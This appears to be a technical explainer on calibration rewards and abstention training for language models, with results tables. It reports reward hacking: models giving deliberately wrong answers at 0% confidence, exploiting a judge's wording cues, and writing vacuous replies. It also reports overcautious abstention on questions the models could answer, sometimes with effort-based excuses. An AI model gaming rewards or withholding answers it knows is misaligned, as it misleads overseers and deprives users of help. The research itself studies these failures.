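Models use these signals poorly when asked how sure they are. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence. On SimpleQA, the ECE ranged from 49.0% to 84.2%, and all twelve models tended to give high confidence to wrong answers. The test's difficulty helps explain the high ECE, since a model that gives 90% confidence every time and is right 30% of the time has an ECE of 60%. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the larger models had an ECE close to zero.

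The twelve models included GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the figures are a poor guide to today's best chatbots. The way the question was asked also caused part of the overconfidence. Wu and colleagues reduced it by asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each, presumably because a model that has to list alternatives assigns some probability to them.

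### Rewarding the answer and its stated confidence

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model's stated confidence makes no difference to its score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses only 0.01.

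To see what this encourages, let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability, which earns it p² on average. With a 20% chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.04 if it states 20% and loses an average of 0.6 if it states 100%.

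This reward still increases with accuracy. A model that raises its chance of being right from 20% to 50% raises its expected reward from 0.04 to 0.25. But going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A plain right-or-wrong reward would add 0.1 in both cases. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less on questions the model usually gets wrong.

### Why calibration can't be the whole reward

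It might seem simpler to reward calibration alone, by dropping the first y and using −(q − y)². This is a proper scoring rule, but it is a disastrous reward. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of

−0.2 × 0.8² − 0.8 × 0.2² = −0.16

Suppose someone asks the model for the capital of France, and it answers "a teapot" with a stated confidence of 0%. The answer is certainly wrong, so the stated confidence is exactly right and the score is 0, the highest possible. Even an attempt with a 99% chance of being right has a lower expected score.

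The guarantee behind a proper scoring rule assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. A weather forecaster, for example, can't change whether it rains. But a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts, so it can score well by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and assigning it a probability near zero.

This is Goodhart's law applied to calibration. When models answer sincerely, a better calibration score indicates that a model knows more or is better at judging what it knows. Once training optimises the score, the model can improve it by changing its answers instead, which resembles the causal variant of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The objective is also flawed even before training, because it gives the teapot a better score than an honest attempt.

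Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if the penalty for poor calibration is small enough. Consider the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With one point added for being right, an honest attempt at p = 0.2 has an expected reward of

0.2 × (1 + ln 0.2) + 0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

The teapot at 0% confidence still scores 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. The same test works for other rewards:

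| Reward | Honest attempt at p = 0.2 | Surely wrong answer at 0% confidence | An attempt is better when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared error | −0.16 | 0 | never |
| Logarithmic score | −0.50 | 0 | never |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.30 | 0 | 65% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −0.12 | 0 | 50% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0.04 | 0 | 0% |

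*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes RLCR's advantage to the squared error being bounded between 0 and 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. This explains why RLCR works, but not every bounded penalty is safe. For example, twice the squared error never exceeds 2, but a reward that subtracts it favours deliberate mistakes on hard questions.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a more exact condition. A reward under which stating the true probability is optimal never favours deliberate mistakes if, at a confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets this condition, since both earn 0 at zero confidence, so its weight on squared error is the largest that avoids the problem. Doubling that weight fails the condition,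 because a right answer then earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The logarithmic score also fails it, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

### A link with error penalties

Rewards for stated confidence are closely related to the penalties used to discourage guessing, which deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer when the confidence threshold is t. If a model states a confidence q, a grader can score it as if it had taken many tests with different thresholds, answering when t was below q and abstaining otherwise.

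If all thresholds count equally, the average score is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) that Wu and colleagues propose for evaluating models. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), so that lenient tests count more, the result is exactly the RLCR reward:

right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −q²

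Tan and colleagues prove that every reward in their safe class has this form, apart from added constants. So training a model to state its confidence this way is equivalent to penalising its errors at many levels of strictness at once.

The choice of weights affects which mistakes are penalised most. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 0.98 under RLCR and 3.6 under BAS. RLCR penalises a model equally for stating a confidence 20 points too high or too low, while BAS penalises overconfidence more heavily. BAS may therefore be the better choice when people act on confident answers without checking them.

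### What the rewards did in training

Damani and colleagues first compared the two combined rewards on an artificial task in which a model had to predict the next of several options, called arms. With the logarithmic version, the model soon learned to name an arm that didn't exist, with 0% confidence, almost every time. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. The squared-error version was right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02, so a comparison based on calibration alone would favor the useless model.

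This confirmed the prediction, but on a task designed to test it. Tan and colleagues looked for the same behaviour on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, with different rewards. The model gave each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. These are the results on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 25.0% | 0.702 | 0.60 |
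| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.317 | 0.53 |
| Minus squared error | 0.01% | 0.005 | too few right answers |
| Logarithmic score | 0.01% | 0.005 | too few right answers |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 63.4% | 0.083 | 0.86 |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 66.8% | 0.024 | 0.82 |

Training with either of the two rewards for confidence alone destroyed the model's ability to answer, on this dataset and the other three. The resulting expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 is about as low as the experiment allowed, because Tan and colleagues converted a stated confidence of 0 to 1/202 (about 0.005) before scoring it.

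Training for correctness alone more than doubled accuracy, but left the model with an average stated confidence of 99%. Its AUROC of 0.53 means its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, accuracy was only 0.6 points lower and the AUROC was 0.82. This is some of the best recent evidence that even a small model has usable information about when it is likely to be wrong, and that it can learn to report this information if it is rewarded for doing so.

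On BigMath, correctness plus the logarithmic score did little damage, although in theory it favours deliberate mistakes whenever p is below 65%. It did far more damage on DeepMath-103K, a harder set of problems, where accuracy was 42.4% with the correctness reward alone and 40.6% with RLCR. Accuracy fell to 0.00% with correctness plus the logarithmic score, and to 0.02% with correctness minus twice the squared error.

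On a third dataset, HotpotQA-Modified, the model gave up selectively. The questions are about supplied passages, and Tan and colleagues removed some of those passages. They classed a question as easy if both relevant passages remained and as hard if neither did.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
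| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

These accuracies fit the derivation well. The logarithmic version, which favours giving up when the chance of being right is below 65%, lowered accuracy more than the version with doubled squared error, which favours giving up below 50%. Both lowered accuracy proportionally more on harder questions. RLCR, which never favours giving up, stayed within a percentage point of the accuracy reached with the correctness reward.

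The theory predicts that a model will still attempt the questions it can usually answer, but on DeepMath-103K, training with the two faulty rewards eliminated right answers even on easy problems. A habit of giving up may spread from hard questions to easy ones during training, much as a habit of answering can spread to questions that have no answer. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the problem arises.

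Ranking scores such as AUROC don't reveal the problem either. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with correctness plus the logarithmic score had an accuracy of 9.5%, an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97. Its confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, probably because it had produced many of the wrong ones on purpose.

The logarithmic score itself does not cause the problem. Tan and colleagues also gave it a weight of about 0.19, at which the model can no longer gain by being wrong on purpose if the lowest possible confidence is 1/202. Accuracy was then 66.6% on BigMath and 43.3% on DeepMath-103K, about the same as with the correctness reward.

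A reward can also pass the test in theory and still lower accuracy. When Tan and colleagues used the BAS formula as a training reward, accuracy was normal on BigMath but only 26.4% on DeepMath-103K, compared with 42.4% when the reward was for correctness alone. Under the BAS formula, an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward than a deliberate mistake, but the difference is tiny when the model's chance of being right is low. At a 20% chance, it is about 0.02, half as much as under RLCR. The model may have had too little incentive to learn hard problems, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

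### Giving up or saying "Unknown"

By the end of training in these experiments, some models gave up by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is better for a user than an invented answer. The grader counted "Unknown" as wrong, so it earned the same reward as the teapot answer.

Subtracting twice the squared error therefore works like a crude rule for abstaining, because the model does better to give up when its chance of being right is below 50%. An error penalty of 1 gives the same threshold. In general, a weight of k on the squared error, where k is at least 1, gives a threshold of (k − 1)/k, as does an error penalty of k − 1. A developer who wants a model to abstain below a certain confidence could choose such a reward, and Tan and colleagues show how to construct one for any threshold. But these rewards give the same score to an admission of ignorance and a made-up answer with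 zero confidence, so they encourage a model to state its probability honestly but not necessarily to answer truthfully.

It is also unclear how a model should respond when a question has no answer. It could say that it lacks the necessary information and state 100% confidence in that reply, or it could guess and state a confidence close to zero. Tan and colleagues leave the choice to future work. In practice, the choice depends on the grading, since the first reply earns a high reward only if it counts as correct under the answer key.

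### What good average calibration hides

RLCR had a low ECE of 0.024 on BigMath overall, but it was less well calibrated on easy and hard questions taken separately. On the easiest third, the model was right 95% of the time and stated an average confidence of 86%. On the hardest third, it was right 31% of the time and stated an average of 50%. It had learned to lower its confidence on hard questions, but not by enough, so someone who asks mainly hard questions would find it overconfident by 19 points.

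RLCR also worked less well on the original HotpotQA, where the model has all the relevant passages. The model's stated confidence was about 12 points too high on average, and its AUROC was only 0.58. The reward can only train a model to report what it can detect about its own mistakes.

Tan and colleagues tested each model on new questions from the dataset used to train it, so their results don't show whether a model trained on mathematics would state sensible confidences about medicine or history. Kadavath and colleagues found that learned predictions transferred imperfectly to new tasks, which is a reason for caution. Tan and colleagues also tested two other models, each with at most 4 billion active parameters, and the results broadly agreed with the theory. No developer of a leading commercial model has published a comparable experiment on it, so the size of the benefit there is uncertain.

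### Why calibration error doesn't measure hallucination

Humanity's Last Exam describes the calibration error it reports as loosely indicative of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give two counterexamples. The first is a model that always answers wrongly and always states a confidence of 0%, so its calibration error is zero even though every answer is false. The second also always states 0% but always answers correctly, so it never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100%.

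The first counterexample is close to what Tan and colleagues produced by rewarding confidence alone. Whether such a model hallucinates depends on how hallucination is defined. If a hallucination has to be presented as fact, a false answer marked 0% isn't one, but Kalai and colleagues count it. They argue that withholding such answers may be better in many applications, particularly when users ignore warnings of low confidence.

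The second counterexample, which doesn't depend on the definition, is a model that understates how likely its answers are to be right. It can have a large calibration error without saying anything false about the world. If a model does give some false answers, a developer could halve its calibration error by making it more confident in its correct answers, without removing any of the false ones.

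## Abstention: training a model to say it does not know

A model that states 10% confidence in a wrong answer warns the user but still shows the answer. If the model abstains, the user never sees it. The difficulty is training a model to say "I don't know" to the questions it would get wrong while still answering the rest.

### Three reasons not to answer

A chatbot may decline, for unrelated reasons, to give the birthday of an obscure person, the birthday of someone who never existed, or instructions for making a nerve agent.

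Whether a model should abstain depends on what it has learned. An obscure person has a birthday, and a model that has learned it should give it. If the person never existed, no model can supply a birthday, so an answer key can list "there is no such person" as the right answer for every model. A safety refusal doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge, because it may know how to make a nerve agent and still decline to explain. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Neither figure measures how often the model admits that it doesn't know a fact.

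Developers who train models to abstain when they don't know the answer mostly leave out questions that a model might decline for other reasons. Reflection removed questions with false premises, several valid answers or answers that change over time. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise assume that every question has an answer a program can check.

A habit that a model learns from one kind of task can spread to others, even when the training data for each is kept separate. When Reflection trained Beam on tasks that required follow-up questions, such as customer service, the model began to ask unnecessary ones in other conversations. Reflection had to add penalties for needless questions and unwarranted refusals.

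### Labelling the questions a model fails

The older way to teach abstention uses labelled examples. The best-known version is R-Tuning, a method from 2023, which Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe and apply in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They asked the model a set of questions, kept the correct answer as the label where the model was right, and changed the label to "I don't know" where it was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce the labels. Gekhman and colleagues similarly replaced the answers to unknown facts.

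These labels fit the particular model's gaps, but training on them is still imitation, and a perfect imitator gives each kind of response as often as it appears in the labels. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right but can't tell which ones it will get wrong. The labels then contain 70 answers and 30 admissions of ignorance, and the model fits them best by abstaining at random 30% of the time. It then gives about 49 right answers, 21 wrong ones and 30 abstentions. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, the net score falls from 40 (70 minus 30) to 28 (49 minus 21).

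The labels also describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. If later training changes what it can answer, some of them become false.

### A reward with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning can set the trade-off directly by giving abstention its own reward. Reflection gives Beam a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above 50%. On the 100 equally hard questions, the average reward is 0.7 for answering and 0.5 for abstaining, so the model should answer all of them.

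Reflection's scheme is equivalent to an error penalty of 1. *TruthRL* (2025), an earlier method, also uses that penalty.

Beam learns from this reward through GRPO, which compares each reply with its group's average. Here are four possible groups of eight replies to the same question, with the amount by which each kind of reply beats or misses the average:

| Replies in the group | Average reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
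|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 2 abstentions | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.375 | none |
| 1 abstention, 7 wrong | 0.0625 | none | +0.4375 | −0.0625 |
| 1 right, 7 wrong | 0.125 | +0.875 | none | −0.125 |
| 8 wrong | 0 | none | none | 0 |

When the model usually knows the answer, the reward makes abstention less likely. When all its other replies are wrong, a single "I don't know" scores above the average, so training reinforces it. If all eight replies are wrong, however, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. An abstention would have earned 0.5, but the algorithm can only reinforce replies that the model has written.

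### Getting the first abstentions

Jha and colleagues ran into this problem with Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small model from IBM. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it abstained on only 0.03% of questions when the prompt allowed it to. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight contains an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a three-outcome reward, the model's correct answers rose from 46% to 66% and its wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%, but it never abstained.

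Reflection faced the same difficulty because Beam rarely abstained at first. It therefore fine-tuned Beam on examples that were about two-thirds abstentions and one-third correct answers. These made up less than 1% of Beam's fine-tuning examples at this stage. To produce them, Reflection used an earlier version of Beam that had already trained on this task, sampling 16 replies per question at six levels of reasoning effort. It kept abstentions from questions where most replies were abstentions and the rest were wrong, and correct answers from questions where most replies were correct and the rest were abstentions.

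Reflection also chose the questions for reinforcement learning by sampling 16 replies to each. It discarded questions whose replies all earned the same reward, sorted the rest into five bands by average reward, and drew equally from each band. In the low bands, it kept only questions with at least one abstention, because a question that draws only wrong answers gives the training no abstention to reinforce, even if the model should abstain on it.

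Teaching abstention beforehand can also do damage. Jha and colleagues tried two preliminary rounds of fine-tuning on Granite. One used the R-Tuning labels, and the other changed a random 30% of the labels to "I don't know". These are the results on MATH after reinforcement learning:

| Preliminary fine-tuning | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
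| Random 30% of labels | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning labels | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The R-Tuning version gave about as many wrong answers as the model that never abstained, but only a third as many right ones. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the model not recovering from the preliminary round, after which it replied "I don't know" about 60% of the time. That can't be the full explanation, because the R-Tuning version abstained at most 8% of the time on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The tests used only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the loss of right answers on MATH is far too large to be chance.

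### What Reflection's reward achieved

A language model judges Beam's replies against a known answer, and Beam can earn more reward from this judge without learning more facts. Reflection first used five reward levels, from a confident right answer at the top, through hedged answers and abstention, to a confident wrong answer at the bottom. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. Reflection then switched to three outcomes, counting hedged answers as abstentions, and instructed the judge to penalise replies with several answers.

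During training, Beam made confident errors less often, while its accuracy on held-out questions it could already answer before training stayed roughly the same. Reflection notes that the training adds no facts, so it reduces wrong answers without increasing right ones.

The training also made abstention more stable. Longer reasoning tends to make Beam commit to an answer. Before reinforcement learning, 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low reasoning effort turned into wrong answers at high effort. Afterwards, 12% did. Since this training made up only about 3% of Beam's reinforcement learning, adding it to a large model seems to take little extra training. However, the evidence comes from the company that sells Beam, which published no version without this training for comparison.

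### What different penalties buy

A developer who wants more caution than a 50% threshold gives can raise the penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues tested different penalties with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Besides the logic puzzles, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA. After a short warm-up that taught the answer format, they trained a separate copy for each penalty. The figures for both tests below are averages over 16 replies per question.

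| Penalty L | Threshold | MATH: right | Wrong | Abstained | MedMCQA: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 points and right answers by only 0.9 points. About 1.4 points of the reduction in wrong answers came from fewer badly formatted answers, which counted as wrong. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.8%, but right answers fell to 62.9% and abstentions rose to 34.4%. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced right answers by 19 points and wrong answers by 2.5 points, so the model lost between seven and eight right answers for each error it avoided. That trade makes sense if an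 error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if the harm is much smaller.

The penalty made the model decline far more questions in medicine, where it was much less accurate. At a penalty of 2, it answered only about a fifth of the questions. About 75% of those answers were right, compared with 50% at no penalty, but most users would have little use for a medical assistant that declines four questions out of five.

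The copies with a penalty abstained more often on harder questions. On MATH, the copy with a penalty of 1 mostly abstained on 154 of the 2,538 problems. The copy with no penalty got 34% of those right, compared with 88.5% of all problems. This selectivity partly carried over to new material. MedQA's questions are long case descriptions, unlike the short questions in MedMCQA. On MedQA, the copy with a penalty of 2 got 18.9% right and 7.1% wrong and abstained on 74.0%, while the copy with no penalty got 52.5% right and 47.5% wrong.

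Jha and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining instead and kept 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If r is the reward for abstaining, answering pays above a probability of (1 + r)/2. Their results on MedMCQA, without any preliminary fine-tuning, show how differently two models can respond:

| Reward r | Threshold | Granite 2B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen3 4B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
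|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10.3% | 41% |

MedMCQA questions have four options, so even a blind guess is right 25% of the time. This means abstaining is never worthwhile when the reward for it is lowest, and neither model abstained at that setting. At the highest reward, Qwen made about a quarter as many errors as at the lowest, but Granite abstained on every question.

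The middle settings did little for Qwen. Before training, when given an "I don't know" option, it answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly, and abstained on 7.3%. After training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, it gave about as many wrong answers and fewer right ones. The test had about 100 questions, so the difference could be noise, but the result is no evidence of a benefit.

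### Giving "I don't know" full marks

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between its reply and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a right answer. This seems risky, because a model could maximize this reward by abstaining on every question.

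The KL penalty prevents this. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, wrong answers are less likely than before, but the ratio of right answers to abstentions is unchanged because both get the same reward.

Suppose the starting model answers a familiar question correctly 80% of the time and wrongly 18% of the time, and abstains 2% of the time. Once training removes the wrong answers, it is right 98% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. On an obscure question, it might start with 1% right answers, 94% wrong answers and 5% abstentions, and end up abstaining 83% of the time. The same reward produces opposite behaviour because the starting model gave more right answers than abstentions on the familiar question but fewer on the obscure one. The calculation is idealised, but it shows why a generous reward for abstaining need not make the model abstain on everything. It also shows how much the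 method relies on a starting model that sometimes abstains.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on requests people had made to a chatbot, with a larger Qwen model as the checker. They then tested it on two question sets, PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They reported the share of wrong answers directly, and the other shares follow from their abstention rates and their accuracy on attempted questions.

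| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| PopQA | After | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA | Before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| GPQA | After | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

On PopQA, training lowered the model's error rate by 44 percentage points and its rate of right answers by about 2 points. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess instead of abstaining, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training hadn't reduced how many questions it could answer correctly. This was the largest reduction in errors per right answer lost in any of these experiments, but the model was still wrong on most of the questions it attempted.

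Chen and colleagues also found that when the KL penalty was too small, the model learned to write very short, uninformative replies, which rarely contradict anything. Tripling the penalty prevented this. A false claim still earns full reward if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it.

### Models that abstain on everything

Other models have also abstained on everything, as Granite did, or come close. Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle model ended up abstaining on everything with a penalty of 20, and their medical model abstained on 99.6% of MedMCQA with a penalty of 10. Bottman and Oblomkov's small mathematics model abstained on nearly everything with a penalty of about 9.

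Abstaining on everything can be the right policy. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% likely to be right, and none of Mohamadi and colleagues' medical models was right that often on the questions it chose to answer. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can also make a model abstain on questions it would get right.

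Suppose that half of the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −4.5, and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering an easy question scores 0.9 × 5.5 − 4.5 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one scores 0.2 × 5.5 − 4.5 = −3.4. The ideal policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

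The same parameters affect every question, so training doesn't choose a policy for each one separately. Early on, the model can only weakly distinguish hard questions from easy ones. The hard questions push it towards abstaining with a force of 3.4, and the easy ones push it towards answering with a force of only 0.45, so it abstains more on both. Its average reward rises from about −1.5 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

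One would expect the model to start answering easy questions again once it had learned to recognise them. Che and colleagues explain why it may not. Let a be the probability of answering, and let v = ln(a/(1 − a)) be the quantity that training adjusts, with v₀ as its starting value. For a question with a chance p of a right answer, the push on v is

a(1 − a) × [p(1 + L) − L − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets is the expected reward for answering, and the last is the pull of the KL penalty back towards the starting model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model stops answering, both therefore have less and less effect on training. A model that never answers can't learn that an answer would have been rewarded, and the KL penalty no longer pulls it back towards its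 old behaviour.

The collapse requires three conditions in their analysis:

- answering every training question would score worse than abstaining on all of them;
- the questions share parameters, so that hard ones affect easy ones;
- the model chooses between answering and abstaining, instead of always answering and adding a confidence.

The scoring condition fits the results for the two models that Jha and colleagues trained. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of MedMCQA right, below the thresholds of 50% and 65% at which it mostly or completely stopped answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, above both thresholds, and kept answering. But the condition alone doesn't produce a collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH model fell short of the 91% accuracy that a penalty of 10 requires, yet it still answered about two thirds of the problems.

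Che and colleagues then tried to produce the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with factual questions. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could nearly always answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, 94% to 97% of its answers were still right.

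In a control experiment, they switched off the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering almost entirely within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 more, and then recovered. At the end, its probability of answering was close to 1 for at least half of the 500 questions, but the average across all 500 was only 0.65. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a quicker recovery with a penalty of 10 on the logic puzzles. Abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300.

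These experiments show what can happen but don't establish what usually happens. Che and colleagues built the mix of questions to meet their scoring condition, used one family of models, and forced the models to make a choice at the first token, a constraint chatbots don't face. They did not test refusals in free text.

### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

The choice of algorithm can also affect whether the size of the penalty matters. GRPO usually takes the difference between each reply's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and earn 0, and one answers. If the answer is right, it earns 1 and its score is √7, or about 2.65. If it is wrong, its score is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty.

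When answers are this rare, a wrong answer counts as much as a right one, whatever penalty the developer chose. The effective threshold falls to 50%, so a penalty of 9, which should stop the model from answering below 90% confidence, instead encourages it to answer at 60%. Che and colleagues confirmed by calculation and in a small experiment that the size of the penalty then makes no difference. Reflection's scheme is unaffected because it already sets the threshold at 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues avoided the problem by using a variant of GRPO without the division.

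Developers often discard groups in which every reply earned the same reward, as Reflection did when choosing its questions. Che and colleagues prove that discarding such groups and sampling new ones during training doesn't fix a collapse. It only removes replies that taught the model nothing, and leaves the average update per sampled reply unchanged.

### Losing right answers

Even without a collapse, cautious models withhold answers they could have given. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on MATH with a penalty of 10, it mostly abstained on 878 problems, and the copy trained without a penalty got 75% of those right. On one logic puzzle, the copy without a penalty was right every time, while the copy with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of attempts.

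An abstention of this kind is dishonest if the model knows the answer, and a three-outcome reward doesn't check for that. The reasons models give for abstaining also deserve some suspicion. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions and found that 59% cited effort, for instance that the problem was taking too long. One model followed the same reasoning that had led another copy to the solution, but stopped just short of it and said the problem was too complex.

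Mohamadi and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers by giving each MATH problem first to the copy with a penalty of 10, then to the copies with penalties of 5, 2 and 1 in turn until one answered. This cascade got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on 4.6%, with an average of 1.5 attempts per problem. Adding the copy without a penalty as a last step raised right answers to 90.0%, but also wrong ones to 10.0%. The copy with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong by itself, so the cascade gains little over a well-chosen single penalty.

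### One model for many levels of risk

Penalizing wrong answers during training fixes how cautious a model is, but the harm a mistake can do varies from user to user. Someone settling a pub quiz and someone checking a drug's dose may well use the same chatbot. It would therefore be convenient to state the penalty in the prompt.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer, without further training, has worked badly. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know." None of the models ever abstained on MedQA. On the harder GPQA, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. Newer models may respond better.

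Mohamadi and colleagues then trained one model on MATH with a penalty that varied by problem, drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points from the lowest stated penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. The reward partly explains this, because a model that ignores the stated penalty receives the same average reward as it would under a fixed penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five. Training can therefore make good progress by settling on a single confidence threshold of 78% before the model learns to use the stated penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

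*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) also proposes a method for training a single model for all levels of risk. One version states a confidence threshold in the prompt and bases the model's reward on that threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues report that this version did not adapt to the threshold either, which suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to their own set-up.

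The alternative is to train the model to state its confidence and leave the decision to abstain until someone uses it. The user's software then hides every answer below the chosen threshold, so one model can serve any level of risk. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained in this way, with the RLCR reward, with their own copies on MATH:

| Penalty L | Stated confidence: right | Wrong | Hidden | Trained to abstain: right | Wrong | Abstained |
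|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The approaches perform similarly when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. When the penalty is 10, using stated confidence loses 20 percentage points more of the right answers, with almost the same number of errors, because the model gave many right answers a confidence below the 91% threshold. Confidence scores that rank answers well enough for a 50% threshold may be too coarse for a stricter one.

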